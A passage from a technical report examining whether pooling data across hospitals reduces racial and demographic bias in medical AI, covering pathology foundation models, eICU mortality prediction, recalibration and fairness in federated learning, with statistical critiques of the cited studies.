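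The method corrects the estimate of a model's accuracy but does not correct the model, which matters more for patients. A developer can get a reliable accuracy estimate this way, then train the final model on every hospital's slides, and that model may still rely on the hospital signatures. Women of African ancestry with breast cancer have a worse prognosis even after accounting for stage and tumour type, and delayed or insufficient treatment may be part of the reason. A survival model could therefore learn to associate the slides of a hospital with many Black patients with poor outcomes, and predict a poor outcome for anyone whose slides look similar.

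### Larger models and the hospital's signature

Developers now often start from a foundation model trained on a very large collection of slides, usually without diagnostic labels, and then train a small classifier on top of it for each task. A foundation model trained on slides from many laboratories might learn to ignore the differences between laboratories.

So far, pooling data from many institutions has not stopped pathology models from encoding the medical centre a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten public models it tested strongly encoded the centre, which was easier to predict from their representations than the type of cancer. A later analysis of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), found that models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation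 of 0.692), though none was fully so. This is modest evidence that scale helps, but it doesn't show whether the variety or the quantity of data was responsible, since bigger collections usually draw on more laboratories.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, tested how badly a hospital's signature could mislead a classifier. They trained it on data in which each hospital supplied only one of two cancer types, then tested it on data in which each hospital supplied only the other type. With one well-known foundation model, accuracy at distinguishing two lung cancers was 80%, compared with 94% when training and test data had the same mix. For two soft-tissue cancers, it fell from 94% to 22%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the soft-tissue classifier was mostly identifying the hospital.

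Real archives are rarely so lopsided. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (*Do Center Biases Propagate?*, 2026) varied the strength of the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data, from none to complete, while keeping the number of slides the same. The test data had no such link. Across six foundation models and four sets of slides, accuracy fell steadily as the link grew stronger. The two models trained on images paired with text were the least affected on some tasks, which suggests that the kind of training matters as well as the amount.

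They also tried ComBat, a standard correction that estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches a model's internal numbers and then reverses the effect. It lowered a combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 set-ups. When hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, removing features typical of a hospital can also remove features typical of the disease.

### Gaps between Black and White patients

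The archive covers many hospitals, but most of its patients are White. In *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models*, Vaidya, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects Black patients. They used the archive and a European atlas of brain tumours to build models that distinguish types of breast cancer and lung cancer, and that predict mutations in the gene IDH1, which affect the treatment of brain tumours. They tested the models on slides from more than 4,300 patients, including patients of their own hospital group in Boston.

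With common methods, the AUC was higher for White patients than for Black patients in all three tasks. The gap was 3.0% for breast cancer, 10.9% for lung cancer and 16.0% for the IDH1 mutation. (Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, the hospital group's press release, gives 3.7% for breast cancer.)

The usual remedies, such as giving more weight to under-represented groups during training, barely narrowed the gaps between groups. Replacing the part of the model that reads the slide with a foundation model narrowed them more than adding bias corrections to weaker models did, but gaps remained. Their exact sizes are uncertain because some groups had few patients.

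This result is better evidence for bigger training datasets than for more diverse ones, though it is sometimes taken as support for both, and Mass General Brigham calls for more diverse datasets. A foundation model differs from an older one in how much data it was trained on, how it learned and how much detail it captures, and any of these could narrow a gap between groups. If richer detail makes the disease easier to recognise in everybody, the groups that a weak model served worst have the most to gain, whether or not their share of the data has changed.

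### Narrowing the gaps without representative data

A team at Harvard Medical School led by Kun-Hsing Yu looked at far more tasks. According to Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, they tested four standard pathology models on a large collection of slides from many institutions, covering 20 types of cancer. They compared the models' diagnostic accuracy across groups by self-reported race, gender and age. All four models had accuracy gaps between groups, which appeared in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and types of breast cancer in younger patients.

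The team found three causes. Some groups had few slides, which is the variance problem described earlier. But some gaps appeared even between groups with similar numbers of slides, for two reasons. Some cancers are more common in certain groups, and the models became better at diagnosing them in those groups. The models also seem to recognise the effects of certain mutations and use them as a sign of a cancer type, which works less well in populations where those mutations are rarer. Pooling slides from more hospitals with the same mix of patients would mainly help with the first cause, because it would not change the other two patterns.

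Yu's team instead changed how the models learn. Their method, FAIR-Path, uses contrastive learning, which adjusts the numbers that represent each slide so that some slides move closer together and others move apart. FAIR-Path teaches a model to emphasise differences between types of cancer and play down differences between demographic groups. Slides of the same cancer from a Black woman and a White man should therefore end up with similar numbers, while slides of two different cancers should stay far apart even if both patients are White men. Alloula and colleagues showed that what a model learns from one group carries over to another under a condition close to this one.

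According to Caruso, FAIR-Path reduced the disparities by around 88%. If this refers to the number of tasks with a gap, about 29 of every 100 tasks had one before and three or four had one afterwards. Yu concludes that developers can reduce bias even when the training data is not fully representative. This matters for the case for pooling because the improvement came from a different training method, not from new hospitals or patients.

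Chen, Verma and colleagues describe the original 29.3% as the share of tasks with *significant* disparities. Statistical tests easily miss a real gap in a group with few patients, so a count of significant gaps can understate the problem for the people the archive under-represents. A task that is no longer counted may also still have a smaller gap.

A large reduction in bias on a pooled collection is also limited evidence that the bias will be small at new hospitals. In chest X-rays, Yang and colleagues found that models with small gaps between groups at the hospital where they were trained often had larger gaps elsewhere. FAIR-Path plays down differences between demographic groups but not between hospitals, so a model could in principle still rely on how a hospital stains its slides, which can disadvantage any group concentrated at a few hospitals. A convincing test would keep whole hospitals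 out of training, as Howard and colleagues did, and compare the gaps between groups at those hospitals with and without FAIR-Path. Yu's team is now working with institutions around the world to measure the bias where patients and laboratory practices differ.

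## Intensive-care records from US hospitals

Intensive-care records allow a more direct test than scans or slides, because one large public collection covers many hospitals and includes patients' race. The eICU Collaborative Research Database holds about 200,000 stays in 208 US hospitals from 2014 and 2015. The hospitals all used a Philips service in which remote staff help monitor very ill patients. Researchers mostly use the data to predict, from the first 24 hours of measurements, which patients will die.

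The database identifies hospitals only by number. Twelve of them have more than 2,000 stays each, and the racial makeup of their patients varies sharply between them. The table shows six of the twelve. Its last column gives the expected number of Black patients in a random sample of 400, the size of the test sets in the main experiments.

| Hospital | Stays | Black patients | Share of patients with known race | Expected in a sample of 400 |
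|---|---|---|---|---|
| 443 | 2,580 | 1,352 | 53% | 210 |
| 243 | 2,812 | 873 | 31% | 124 |
| 73 | 4,320 | 622 | 15% | 58 |
| 264 | 3,745 | 263 | 7% | 28 |
| 420 | 3,425 | 157 | 5% | 18 |
| 199 | 2,529 | 42 | 2% | 7 |

Hospital 199 has too few Black patients for a model to learn much about them, while hospital 443 has many. If the argument for pooling is right, adding 1,000 patients from a hospital like 443 to the training data should make a model for hospital 199 work better for the Black patients there.

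### The general case for combining hospitals

There is good evidence that pooling improves average accuracy. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) used 50,106 stays at 46 of the hospitals. They trained a logistic regression on half of the hospitals and tested it on each of the others. At hospital 73, the largest in the test half, the shared model had an AUC of 0.849. A local model's AUC started at 0.614 and reached only 0.796 after training on 2,400 of the hospital's own patients. The shared model's performance varied widely across the other test hospitals, with AUCs from 0.688 to 0.933.

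The variety of training data seems to matter as well as the quantity. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) reports that models trained on eICU could still use the timing of measurements to make predictions at new hospitals, even when the researchers cut the training data to the size of a smaller collection. But in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) found in data from Dresden and Boston that local models generally performed better once they had enough local patients.

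Johnson and colleagues gave their model each patient's race as an input, but they did not report results by race.

### Adding one hospital to another

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied whether a hospital that has used all its own records should add records from elsewhere. They trained models on 1,500 patients from each of the 12 large hospitals, then on pairs of hospitals, and tested each model on 400 patients from the target hospital. Adding hospital 443's patients to the training data raised the AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

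The dilemma is that extra records reduce the error from small samples but can also make the training data less like the target hospital's patients. Let $\delta$ be a measure of how far one set of patients is from another. For a broad family of such measures, the distance between a mixture of hospitals and the target hospital satisfies

$$\delta(\text{mixture}, \text{target}) \le \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\delta(k, \text{target})$$

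where $n_k$ is the number of records from hospital $k$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a target hospital adds equal numbers of records from two others, at distances of 0.4 and 0.7. Its own records are at distance 0, so the limit for the mixture rises from 0 to 0.2 with the first addition and to about 0.37 with the second. A greater distance raises the theoretical limit on the model's error, though the error itself may still fall because there is more data.

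Shen and colleagues looked for a way to choose hospitals without training a full model on each. Their best method was a similarity score. They trained a simple classifier to tell the target hospital's patients from another hospital's, then averaged the probabilities it gave to patients of one of the two. A score near 0.5 means the classifier can't separate the two groups, and a score near 1 means they are very different. The more different two hospitals were, the worse a model trained at one tended to work at the other, but the correlation was only −0.30, so the score accounts for about 9% of the variation. Differences between hospitals in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict how well a model transferred, although race came close (p = 0.05).

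Even a weak similarity score can help in choosing which hospitals to pool data with. At hospital 199, a model trained on the hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Hospitals 199 and 443 had the same three most similar hospitals (458, 167 and 300), even though 2% of patients are Black at one and 53% at the other, so the score probably reflects something other than race.

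When hospital 443 added data from its three most similar partners, accuracy for its worst-served racial group rose from 0.583 to 0.833, but the same step at hospital 199 lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500. Shen and colleagues attribute the fall to small samples. The scores are consistent with this, since a model that is right about three of four patients, and then about two of the same four, scores exactly 0.750 and 0.500. The rise at hospital 443 may be just as unreliable. Most of its patients are Black, so the worst-served group there was probably a much smaller one.

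### The effect on each racial group

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied the racial results more thoroughly. Two of the three also wrote the earlier paper. Using the same 12 hospitals, they trained a baseline model on 1,000 patients from the target hospital and tested it on 400 others from that hospital. They then retrained it after adding 1,000 patients from another hospital or, as a control, 1,000 more from the target hospital. They also tried adding only the other hospital's patients from one racial group, usually far fewer than 1,000. The main results are for logistic regression. The researchers repeated all the experiments with boosted decision trees and with an LSTM, a neural network that reads measurements in order.

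Averaged over the target hospitals, accuracy for Black patients changed by +4.2 percentage points with the best added source, +0.6 with the median source and −4.1 with the worst. For White patients, the changes were +2.3, +0.7 and −3.4. A hospital that picked a partner at random would therefore gain almost nothing on average for its Black patients, and could lose about as much as it could gain. The best source helped Black patients more than White patients, so adding data could in principle narrow a gap, but the best source for each group was identified only after looking at that group's test results.

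Averages over all patients hid much of this. At hospital 458, every added source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly every one reduced it for patients in the category "Other". At hospital 420, the additions improved results for White patients but sometimes made them much worse for Black patients, even when the new records came from hospital 420 itself. At hospital 167, every addition raised the overall AUC and lowered the AUC for Black patients. This consistent pattern is weaker evidence than it appears, because all the comparisons at a hospital use the same baseline model and the same test patients. If the baseline happened to do well on a few Black patients, every addition would look harmful.

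### Rules for choosing whose data to add

Tan and colleagues tested three rules that a hospital might use to choose a partner to benefit a particular group. The hospital could pick the partner with the highest share of that group, the one with the most patients from it, or the one whose patients from that group are most similar to its own by the score described above. None of the three rules had a statistically significant relationship with the change in the group's accuracy, with either logistic regression or boosted trees.

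This is the most important negative result in the study, because the first two rules are roughly what people mean when they call for more diverse data. The result also departs from the subgroup scaling law, which assumes that new records come from the same distribution as the old ones.

With the LSTM, however, all three rules predicted gains for Black patients, though not for other groups. Tan and colleagues consider this too inconsistent to rely on. It could be chance, since they tested several rules on several groups and models. But neural networks need more data than logistic regression, so a group's own records may matter more for them.

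The researchers also repeated the work on MIMIC-IV, the records of Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, treating elective, emergency and urgent admissions as three separate sources. Again, neither a group's share of the data nor its number of patients predicted how pooling affected it, although there were only nine combinations to compare for each group. The published tables disagree about which changes belong to which race. The group changes add up to the overall change only if the column headings in one table are misplaced by one column. If so, adding emergency patients to the urgent model raised overall accuracy by 0.5 points but lowered it by 1.8 points for Black patients. The urgent group contains only 17 Black patients, so this is weak evidence for or against pooling.

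### Predicting the right number of deaths

Having found that race and similarity predicted little, Tan and colleagues turned to mean discrepancy. This is the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will die and the share that does die, ignoring the sign. (The term can also refer to the distance between two datasets' average features, as it did earlier, but that is a different quantity.) Writing $\hat{y}_i$ for the prediction and $y_i$ for the outcome of patient $i$, each 1 for death and 0 for survival, they show that

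$$\text{discrepancy} = \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)\right| \;\le\; 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

Suppose a test set includes 100 Black patients, of whom 10 die, and the model predicts 18 deaths. The discrepancy is 0.08, so the accuracy is at most 0.92. If 7 of the 18 do die, the model has raised 11 false alarms and missed 3 deaths, and its accuracy is 0.86.

In the experiments, accuracy was lower for groups with a larger discrepancy. When adding a hospital reduced the discrepancy for a minority group, accuracy for that group tended to rise. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend adding the source that most reduces the discrepancy for the group of interest.

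Much of this relationship is arithmetic. A model's errors are its false alarms plus its missed deaths, and the discrepancy is the difference between the two, so

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \text{discrepancy} - 2 \times \min(\text{false alarms}, \text{missed deaths})$$

with both kinds of error expressed as shares of all patients. In the example, 1 − 0.08 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.86. Missed deaths can't exceed the death rate, which *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) gives as 5.5% for eICU. The last term is then at most 11 points, and accuracy can only move within that distance of the ceiling. A strong correlation between the two is therefore to be expected, and it doesn't explain why one hospital's data helps and another's doesn't.

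The rule is also hard to apply in advance, because a hospital would have to train a model with each candidate's data and then compare the predictions with its own patients' outcomes. Discrepancy is easier to check than accuracy, though, because it requires only the group's death rate, not a record of who died.

*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports that a standard severity score predicted hospital death rates of 11 to 12% for the ethnic groups in eICU, when the actual rates were 8 to 9%. The score still ranked patients well in every group, with AUCs from 0.86 to 0.89. When a score ranks patients well but gets the death rate wrong, a hospital may only need to correct the predicted risks.

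### What recalibration adds

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's predicted risks to match observed outcomes. Tan and colleagues did this with isotonic regression, fitted on 200 extra patients drawn from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data. The method sorts patients by predicted risk and replaces each prediction with the death rate among patients with similar scores. A patient with a higher original score never receives a lower adjusted risk than a patient with a lower score. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a hospital added another's data.

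| Added source | Black | Black, recalibrated | White | White, recalibrated | Other | Other, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +2.3 | +2.8 | +6.1 | +8.7 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +2.2 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | +1.2 | −3.4 | −13.0 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that data selection and recalibration work best together and that the combination also improves the worst outcomes. Their figures support this only for White patients, whose best, median and worst results all improved with recalibration. For Black patients, recalibration improved the result with the median source but reduced the best gain and made the worst result worse. For patients in the "Other" category, it increased the worst loss from 3.4 points to 13.0.

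A likely reason is that the correction was fitted to only 200 patients, who would include about 11 deaths at a death rate of 5.5%. Half of them came from the added hospital. Most were usually White, and a single correction fitted to everybody will mostly suit the majority.

In a Dutch study, *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data from two hospitals to predict death or a return to intensive care within a week of discharge. It did as well as the local models at those two hospitals but overestimated the risk at a third, predicting 8.1% on average when the actual rate was 5.9%. Almost all of the error came from cardiac-surgery patients, for whom it predicted 6.8% against an actual 2.2%. For the other patients it predicted 9.3% against an actual 9.2%, so a single correction applied to everyone would make the predictions for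 this group too low.

If the third hospital scaled all the risks down until the overall average was right, the prediction for cardiac-surgery patients would fall to about 5%, still more than twice the true rate. The prediction for everyone else would fall to about 6.8%, well below the true 9.2%. The hospital would have to recalibrate each group separately. If a pooled model misjudges Black and White patients by different amounts, they would also need separate recalibration, and hospital 199 does not have enough Black patients for that.

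### How much seven patients can show

A test set of 400 patients at hospital 199 includes about seven Black patients, so changing one prediction shifts the accuracy for that group by about 14 percentage points. Tan and colleagues averaged their results over five splits of the data, but the hospital recorded only 42 stays by Black patients in total.

Chance variation in small test sets may explain a good part of the headline result. Hospital 264 has about 28 Black patients in each test set, a middling number among the 12 hospitals. If two equally good models made different predictions for one patient in ten, their accuracy on those 28 patients would typically differ by about 6 percentage points by chance, or by 2.7 points after averaging five separate test sets. If no added hospital had any real effect and the measured changes varied by that much, the best of 11 additions would show a gain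 of a little over 4 points and the worst a loss of about the same size, close to the reported +4.2 and −4.1.

The choice of partner may still matter. The changes in overall AUC that Shen and colleagues found rest on far more patients and training runs than the racial results do. But the racial results can't show whether some partners help Black patients and others harm them, or whether no partner makes much difference. The same problem weakens the finding that the selection rules fail, because even a good rule can't predict changes that are mostly noise.

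Accuracy is also a poor measure of a model that predicts rare deaths, since one that never predicted death would be 94.5% accurate on eICU. A model can become more accurate just by flagging fewer people, even if it then misses some who die. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in MIMIC-IV. A common fairness method that gives some training patients more weight than others scored well on accuracy and AUC and raised almost no false alarms. But in a typical ethnic group it caught only about 15 to 45% of the patients who died, while the other methods caught 70 to 96%.

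The share of deaths a model predicts is a better measure, but it is imprecise when a group has few deaths. Noman and colleagues report that their own model predicted 40% of deaths among Black women whose insurance was neither Medicare nor Medicaid. That is two of five deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 77%. Tan and colleagues also report AUC and find the same uneven pattern, but they had to leave some results blank because some groups had no deaths. Among 28 patients, one would expect one or two deaths.

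A stronger version of the experiment could use the same data with a larger test set. After training on 1,000 stays, Hospital 443 would have about 1,600 left, about 830 of them by Black patients. At the average death rate, around 45 of those 830 stays would end in death, compared with about 12 stays by Black patients in a test set of 400. A newer network, described in *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)*, would allow a still stronger test. It covers 94,356 admissions to 33 US hospitals in eight health systems, in which between 7% and 66% of patients are Black.

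### Larger pools and the gap in missed deaths

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used eICU to compare the share of deaths that models missed among African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken together, with the share missed among everyone else. When they trained a model at one large hospital and tested it at another, the two shares differed by a median of 9.3 percentage points. The model missed a larger share of the minority group's deaths in some pairs of hospitals and a smaller share in others.

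Singh and colleagues then pooled the hospitals into four regions, trained models on one region and tested them on another. AUCs varied less, with the middle half between 0.795 and 0.813, compared with 0.778 to 0.832 for single hospitals. Calibration also improved, and the median racial gap fell to 4.0 points. They nonetheless conclude that pooling did not alleviate the disparities, because sizeable gaps remained and varied a lot between pairs of regions.

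The fall in the gap and the gap that remains are both hard to interpret because the regional test sets had 5,000 patients and the single-hospital ones had 1,631. If 15 minority patients die in a test set and the model misses about 30% of deaths, chance alone moves the share missed by about 12 points either way, compared with about 7 points if 45 die. Larger test sets would therefore show smaller gaps even if pooling had not reduced bias.

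The largest recent experiment, *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida, 2026), simulated federated learning across 49 eICU hospitals with almost 100,000 stays, about 10% of which ended in death. The model used age, sex, race, unit type, admission source and 11 laboratory tests. The best of the seven federated methods was SCAFFOLD, which corrects each hospital's updates for drift towards its own data. Its AUC was 0.819, against 0.818 for a centralised model, so keeping the records at each hospital did not lower the AUC.

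| Group | Deaths per test | AUC, federated averaging | AUC, SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,545 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| Black | 225 | 0.807 | 0.815 |
| Hispanic | 79 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| Asian | 35 | 0.791 | 0.800 |
| Other or unknown | 110 | 0.837 | 0.846 |

The AUC under SCAFFOLD ranged from 0.800 to 0.846 across racial groups, but the lowest figure is for Asian patients, with only 35 deaths per test. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.80 based on so few deaths is uncertain by about 0.09 either way in a single test. Black and White patients, the two groups with the most deaths, differed by only 0.003. Differences by age and hospital were larger than that. The AUC was 0.788 for patients aged 65 or over and 0.839 for younger ones, and it ranged from 0.772 to 0.871 across hospitals.

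A model can have similar AUCs across groups and still flag them unequally. The training method also overstated risk for all patients. A simple recalibration on pooled data cut the average calibration error from 0.277 to 0.006, but Tertulino and colleagues did not report calibration by race, so the predicted risks may still be inaccurate for some groups.

The study does not show whether federation narrowed a racial gap, because Tertulino and colleagues never trained a model on one hospital's records alone. The closest comparison was a brief round of further training of the shared model at each hospital, which raised the AUC by at most 0.002. They also gave no racial breakdown for the centralised model. The main experiment included only hospitals with at least 100 deaths, which excluded 158 smaller hospitals. In the hospital networks described earlier, small hospitals gained the most from joint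 training.

An older and smaller study, *Improving Fairness in AI Models on Electronic Health Records* (2023), does include the missing comparison between local and federated models. It used MIMIC-III, an earlier edition of the Boston records, and divided patients among five simulated hospitals. When the division was random, federated averaging raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.6% and the share of deaths correctly predicted in the worst-served racial group from 63% to 69%. When the hospitals had different racial mixes, that share rose from 64% to 74%. In both cases, results also became more equal across groups.

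Advocates of pooling predict this result, and the models in every arm were trained to hide race, so that training alone can't explain the difference. But the five "hospitals" were one intensive-care service with the same doctors, equipment and record-keeping. Pooling gave each of them more patients from the distribution it already had, which doesn't happen when a real hospital adds another hospital's records.

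## Federated training across US states and medical imaging sites

Standard federated averaging has the same objective as centralised training, so in theory the two should leave similar fairness gaps. But each site trains for a while on its own records before the server averages the results, which could produce a different model. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, tested this by training local, centralised and federated models on the same records.

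### The same census records, trained three ways

Chang and Shokri treated the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as 51 parties, each with 1,000 census records for training and 2,000 for testing. A small neural network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, had public health insurance, or had a job. Its inputs included sex and race, which had nine categories. They measured the equalised-odds difference within each state, using the largest difference between any two groups, and averaged it over the states and five training runs.

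| Task and groups | Local | Centralised | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Health coverage, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

Joint training raised accuracy on every task. On income, it rose from 73.8% to 78.7% with a centralised model and to 78.5% with a federated one. The gaps also narrowed on health coverage and employment, by up to about a third, and the federated model did at least as well as the centralised one. One would expect this if much of the local models' unfairness came from having only 1,000 records.

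The paper's abstract says that federated learning leaves more bias than centralised training, but among the census tasks this holds only for income. The text uses income by race to show the benefit of centralised training, then switches to income by sex to show the harm of federated learning. It does not mention that centralised training also widened the gap by sex, from 0.146 with separate state models to 0.177. That is about 60% of the rise to 0.198 under federated learning, so most of the increase seems to come from using one model for every state, and the rest from the federated method. The split is rough, because the centralised figure varied by about 0.03 between runs. Demographic parity shows the same order more clearly, with gaps of 0.167 for separate models, 0.203 for centralised training and 0.217 for federated learning.

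The income gaps by race are too noisy to show whether federated training narrows or widens them. The federated and local figures differ by 0.008, while each varied by more than 0.02 between runs. As with the age gaps on chest X-rays, chance also inflates the largest difference between groups when the groups are small. If 0.5% of a state's people belong to one racial category, the test set has about ten of them. If three of the ten earn over $50,000, the model can only identify 0, 33, 67 or 100% of those three.

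Chang and Shokri suggest a possible reason why income is different. The states' mixes of groups vary more in the income data than in the other two datasets, and federated averaging diverges most from centralised training when sites differ. But federated training may also widen the gap between groups when sites are alike. In a test where a network predicted whether celebrities in photographs were young, they divided the photographs among the parties at random, and the gap between the sexes was 0.219 with local models, 0.222 with a centralised model and 0.264 with a federated one.

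Changing the federated algorithm did not help much on the income task. Four alternatives to federated averaging had gaps by sex of 0.199 to 0.203. A fifth, SCAFFOLD, had a gap of 0.099, but its accuracy was 69.5%, lower than that of the local models. SCAFFOLD was the best method in the intensive-care study by Tertulino and colleagues, so a method that does well on one federation may not do well on another.

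### How one state's bias reaches another

All 51 states receive the same federated model, but they don't benefit equally. On the income task, states whose local model had a large fairness gap tended to get a fairer model by joining, while states whose local model had a small gap tended to get a more biased one. Chang and Shokri call this bias propagation.

The correlation behind this claim has the same weakness as the one in the blood-donation study, because a state's local gap is part of the calculation of its benefit. Their second test avoids that problem. In every round they recalculated the average without one state's parameters, and checked what happened to the gap in each of the other states. The influence of state $i$ on state $j$ is

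$$I_{i,j} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\Delta(\theta_{t,-i}, D_j) - \Delta(\theta_t, D_j)\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the fairness gap, $D_j$ is state $j$'s data, $\theta_t$ is the shared model after round $t$, and $\theta_{t,-i}$ is the same average with state $i$ left out. If leaving out a state makes the gap elsewhere larger, that state was helping, and its influence is positive. States with large local gaps had negative influence on the others, and it built up steadily through training. States with small gaps had positive influence.

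Local training and averaging had opposite effects on the gap. When the least biased state trained the shared model on its own records, the gap shrank, and averaging with the other states widened it again. In the most biased state, local training widened the gap and averaging narrowed it.

To locate the bias, Chang and Shokri estimated how much each input contributed to each prediction. Sex contributed heavily, pushing predictions of a high income up for men and down for women. The other inputs contributed about equally for both. The researchers then examined the parameters that multiply the sex input in the network's first layer, 104 out of 1,792 (about 6%). Local training in the most biased state made these parameters larger, and averaging passed part of the increase on to all the states.

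They checked this by rescaling the 104 parameters in the finished federated model and leaving the rest alone.

| Sex parameters multiplied by | Equalised-odds gap | Demographic-parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.198 | 0.217 | 78.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 77.9% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 67% |

Rescaling the other parameters in the first layer barely affected the gap, which is convincing evidence that the income model's gap came from its direct use of sex. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because multiplying the parameters for sex by 0.1 nearly deletes sex from the inputs, and a developer could delete it before training.

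The finding will not apply directly to models that never receive the sensitive attribute. Chang and Shokri point out that such models can still become biased through a postcode or another correlated feature, and they leave open which parameters would then encode the bias. In a hospital network, the proxy might be the image texture a scanner produces, which a network encodes across many parameters, so shrinking 6% of them would not remove the bias.

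A more general remedy is reweighting. Before training, each state gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated, such as women with high incomes. Reweighting by sex cut the income gap by sex from 0.198 to 0.045 and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, although the model then served men somewhat worse. The racial gap stayed at 0.521. Reweighting by race instead cut the racial gap from 0.514 to 0.367 and left the gap by sex at 0.196. Each correction reduced only the gap it targeted, which is awkward for a network whose members worry about different groups.

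### Fair overall and unfair at every site

Chang and Shokri measured gaps inside each state. A regulator might care more about the gap across the whole country, and the two can be completely different. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, explain why with three examples of two banks that share a model for approving loans. The table assumes that the banks are the same size and shows the difference between men's and women's approval rates.

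| Customers | Who gets a loan | Gap overall | Gap within each bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix of men and women at both banks | Men at both banks | 100 points | 100 points |
| Bank one 90% women, bank two 90% men | Nobody at bank one, everybody at bank two | 80 points | 0 |
| Same mix at both banks | Men at bank one, women at bank two | 0 | 100 points |

When customers are sorted between banks, as in the middle row, each bank treats men and women identically, but overall 90% of men and 10% of women get loans. The sorted hospitals earlier in this report are a milder case of this. In the bottom row, each bank lends to only one sex, but the two biases run in opposite directions and cancel in the total, so an audit of the combined figures would find nothing wrong.

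Hamman and Dutta measure disparity with mutual information, which is how much a model's decision reveals about the person's sensitive attribute. It is zero when the decision reveals nothing. They show that

$$\text{overall disparity} = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}$$

$$\text{within-site disparity} = \text{unique} + \text{masked}$$

The unique part is unfairness unrelated to the site, as in the top row of the table. The redundant part comes from sorting, and the masked part comes from biases that cancel. None of the three can be negative. If every site becomes perfectly fair, the unique and masked parts are zero, but the redundant part can remain, so the network can still be unfair. Likewise, a network that is fair overall can still have masked disparity at its sites.

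If every site has the same mix of groups, the redundant part is zero and fairness at every site implies fairness overall. Hamman and Dutta confirmed this pattern by training federated models on older census income records, divided between two parties. When each party had the same share of women, most of the disparity was unique. As the shares moved apart, the unique part shrank and the other two parts grew. *LoGoFair* (2025) likewise reports that the difference between overall and per-site fairness narrows as the sites' data becomes more alike.

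American hospitals serve very different mixes of patients, so a network will often have to choose between fairness across the whole network and fairness within each hospital, or lose accuracy to get both. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* that a hospital network needs both, because it must be fair to everyone it serves and each hospital must be fair to its own patients. Their method trains an ordinary federated model, then adjusts its predictions separately for each group at each site. An optimisation step finds the adjustments that lose the least accuracy while keeping the gaps between groups below chosen limits. The accuracy lost depends on how well the model can predict for each group at each hospital, which adjustments after training cannot improve.

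In the earlier example, sensitivity was 0.70 at hospital A, where most patients are Black, and 0.85 at hospital B, where most are White, and each hospital had the same sensitivity for both groups. Closing the overall gap while keeping each hospital fair requires the same sensitivity at both. If A's scans are too poor to support more than 0.70 without too many false alarms, B's sensitivity has to drop to 0.70, with no benefit to A's patients.

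Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, discuss this levelling down for fairness between sites. If a model has exactly equal error at every site, no site can have a lower error than the lowest achievable at the hardest site. They propose equalising how far the shared model falls short, at each site, of the best model that site could train alone. This protects hospital B, but it treats A's worse results as normal and so leaves most of the racial gap in place.

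### Changing the weights in the average

Federated averaging weights each site by its number of records, so if the largest sites train biased models, the shared model takes on their bias. *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) measures bias as the true-positive rate (sensitivity) for the disadvantaged group minus the rate for the other group, so a negative gap means the model misses a larger share of positive cases in the disadvantaged group. In every round, it adjusts each site's weight according to how the gap at that site compares with the overall gap.

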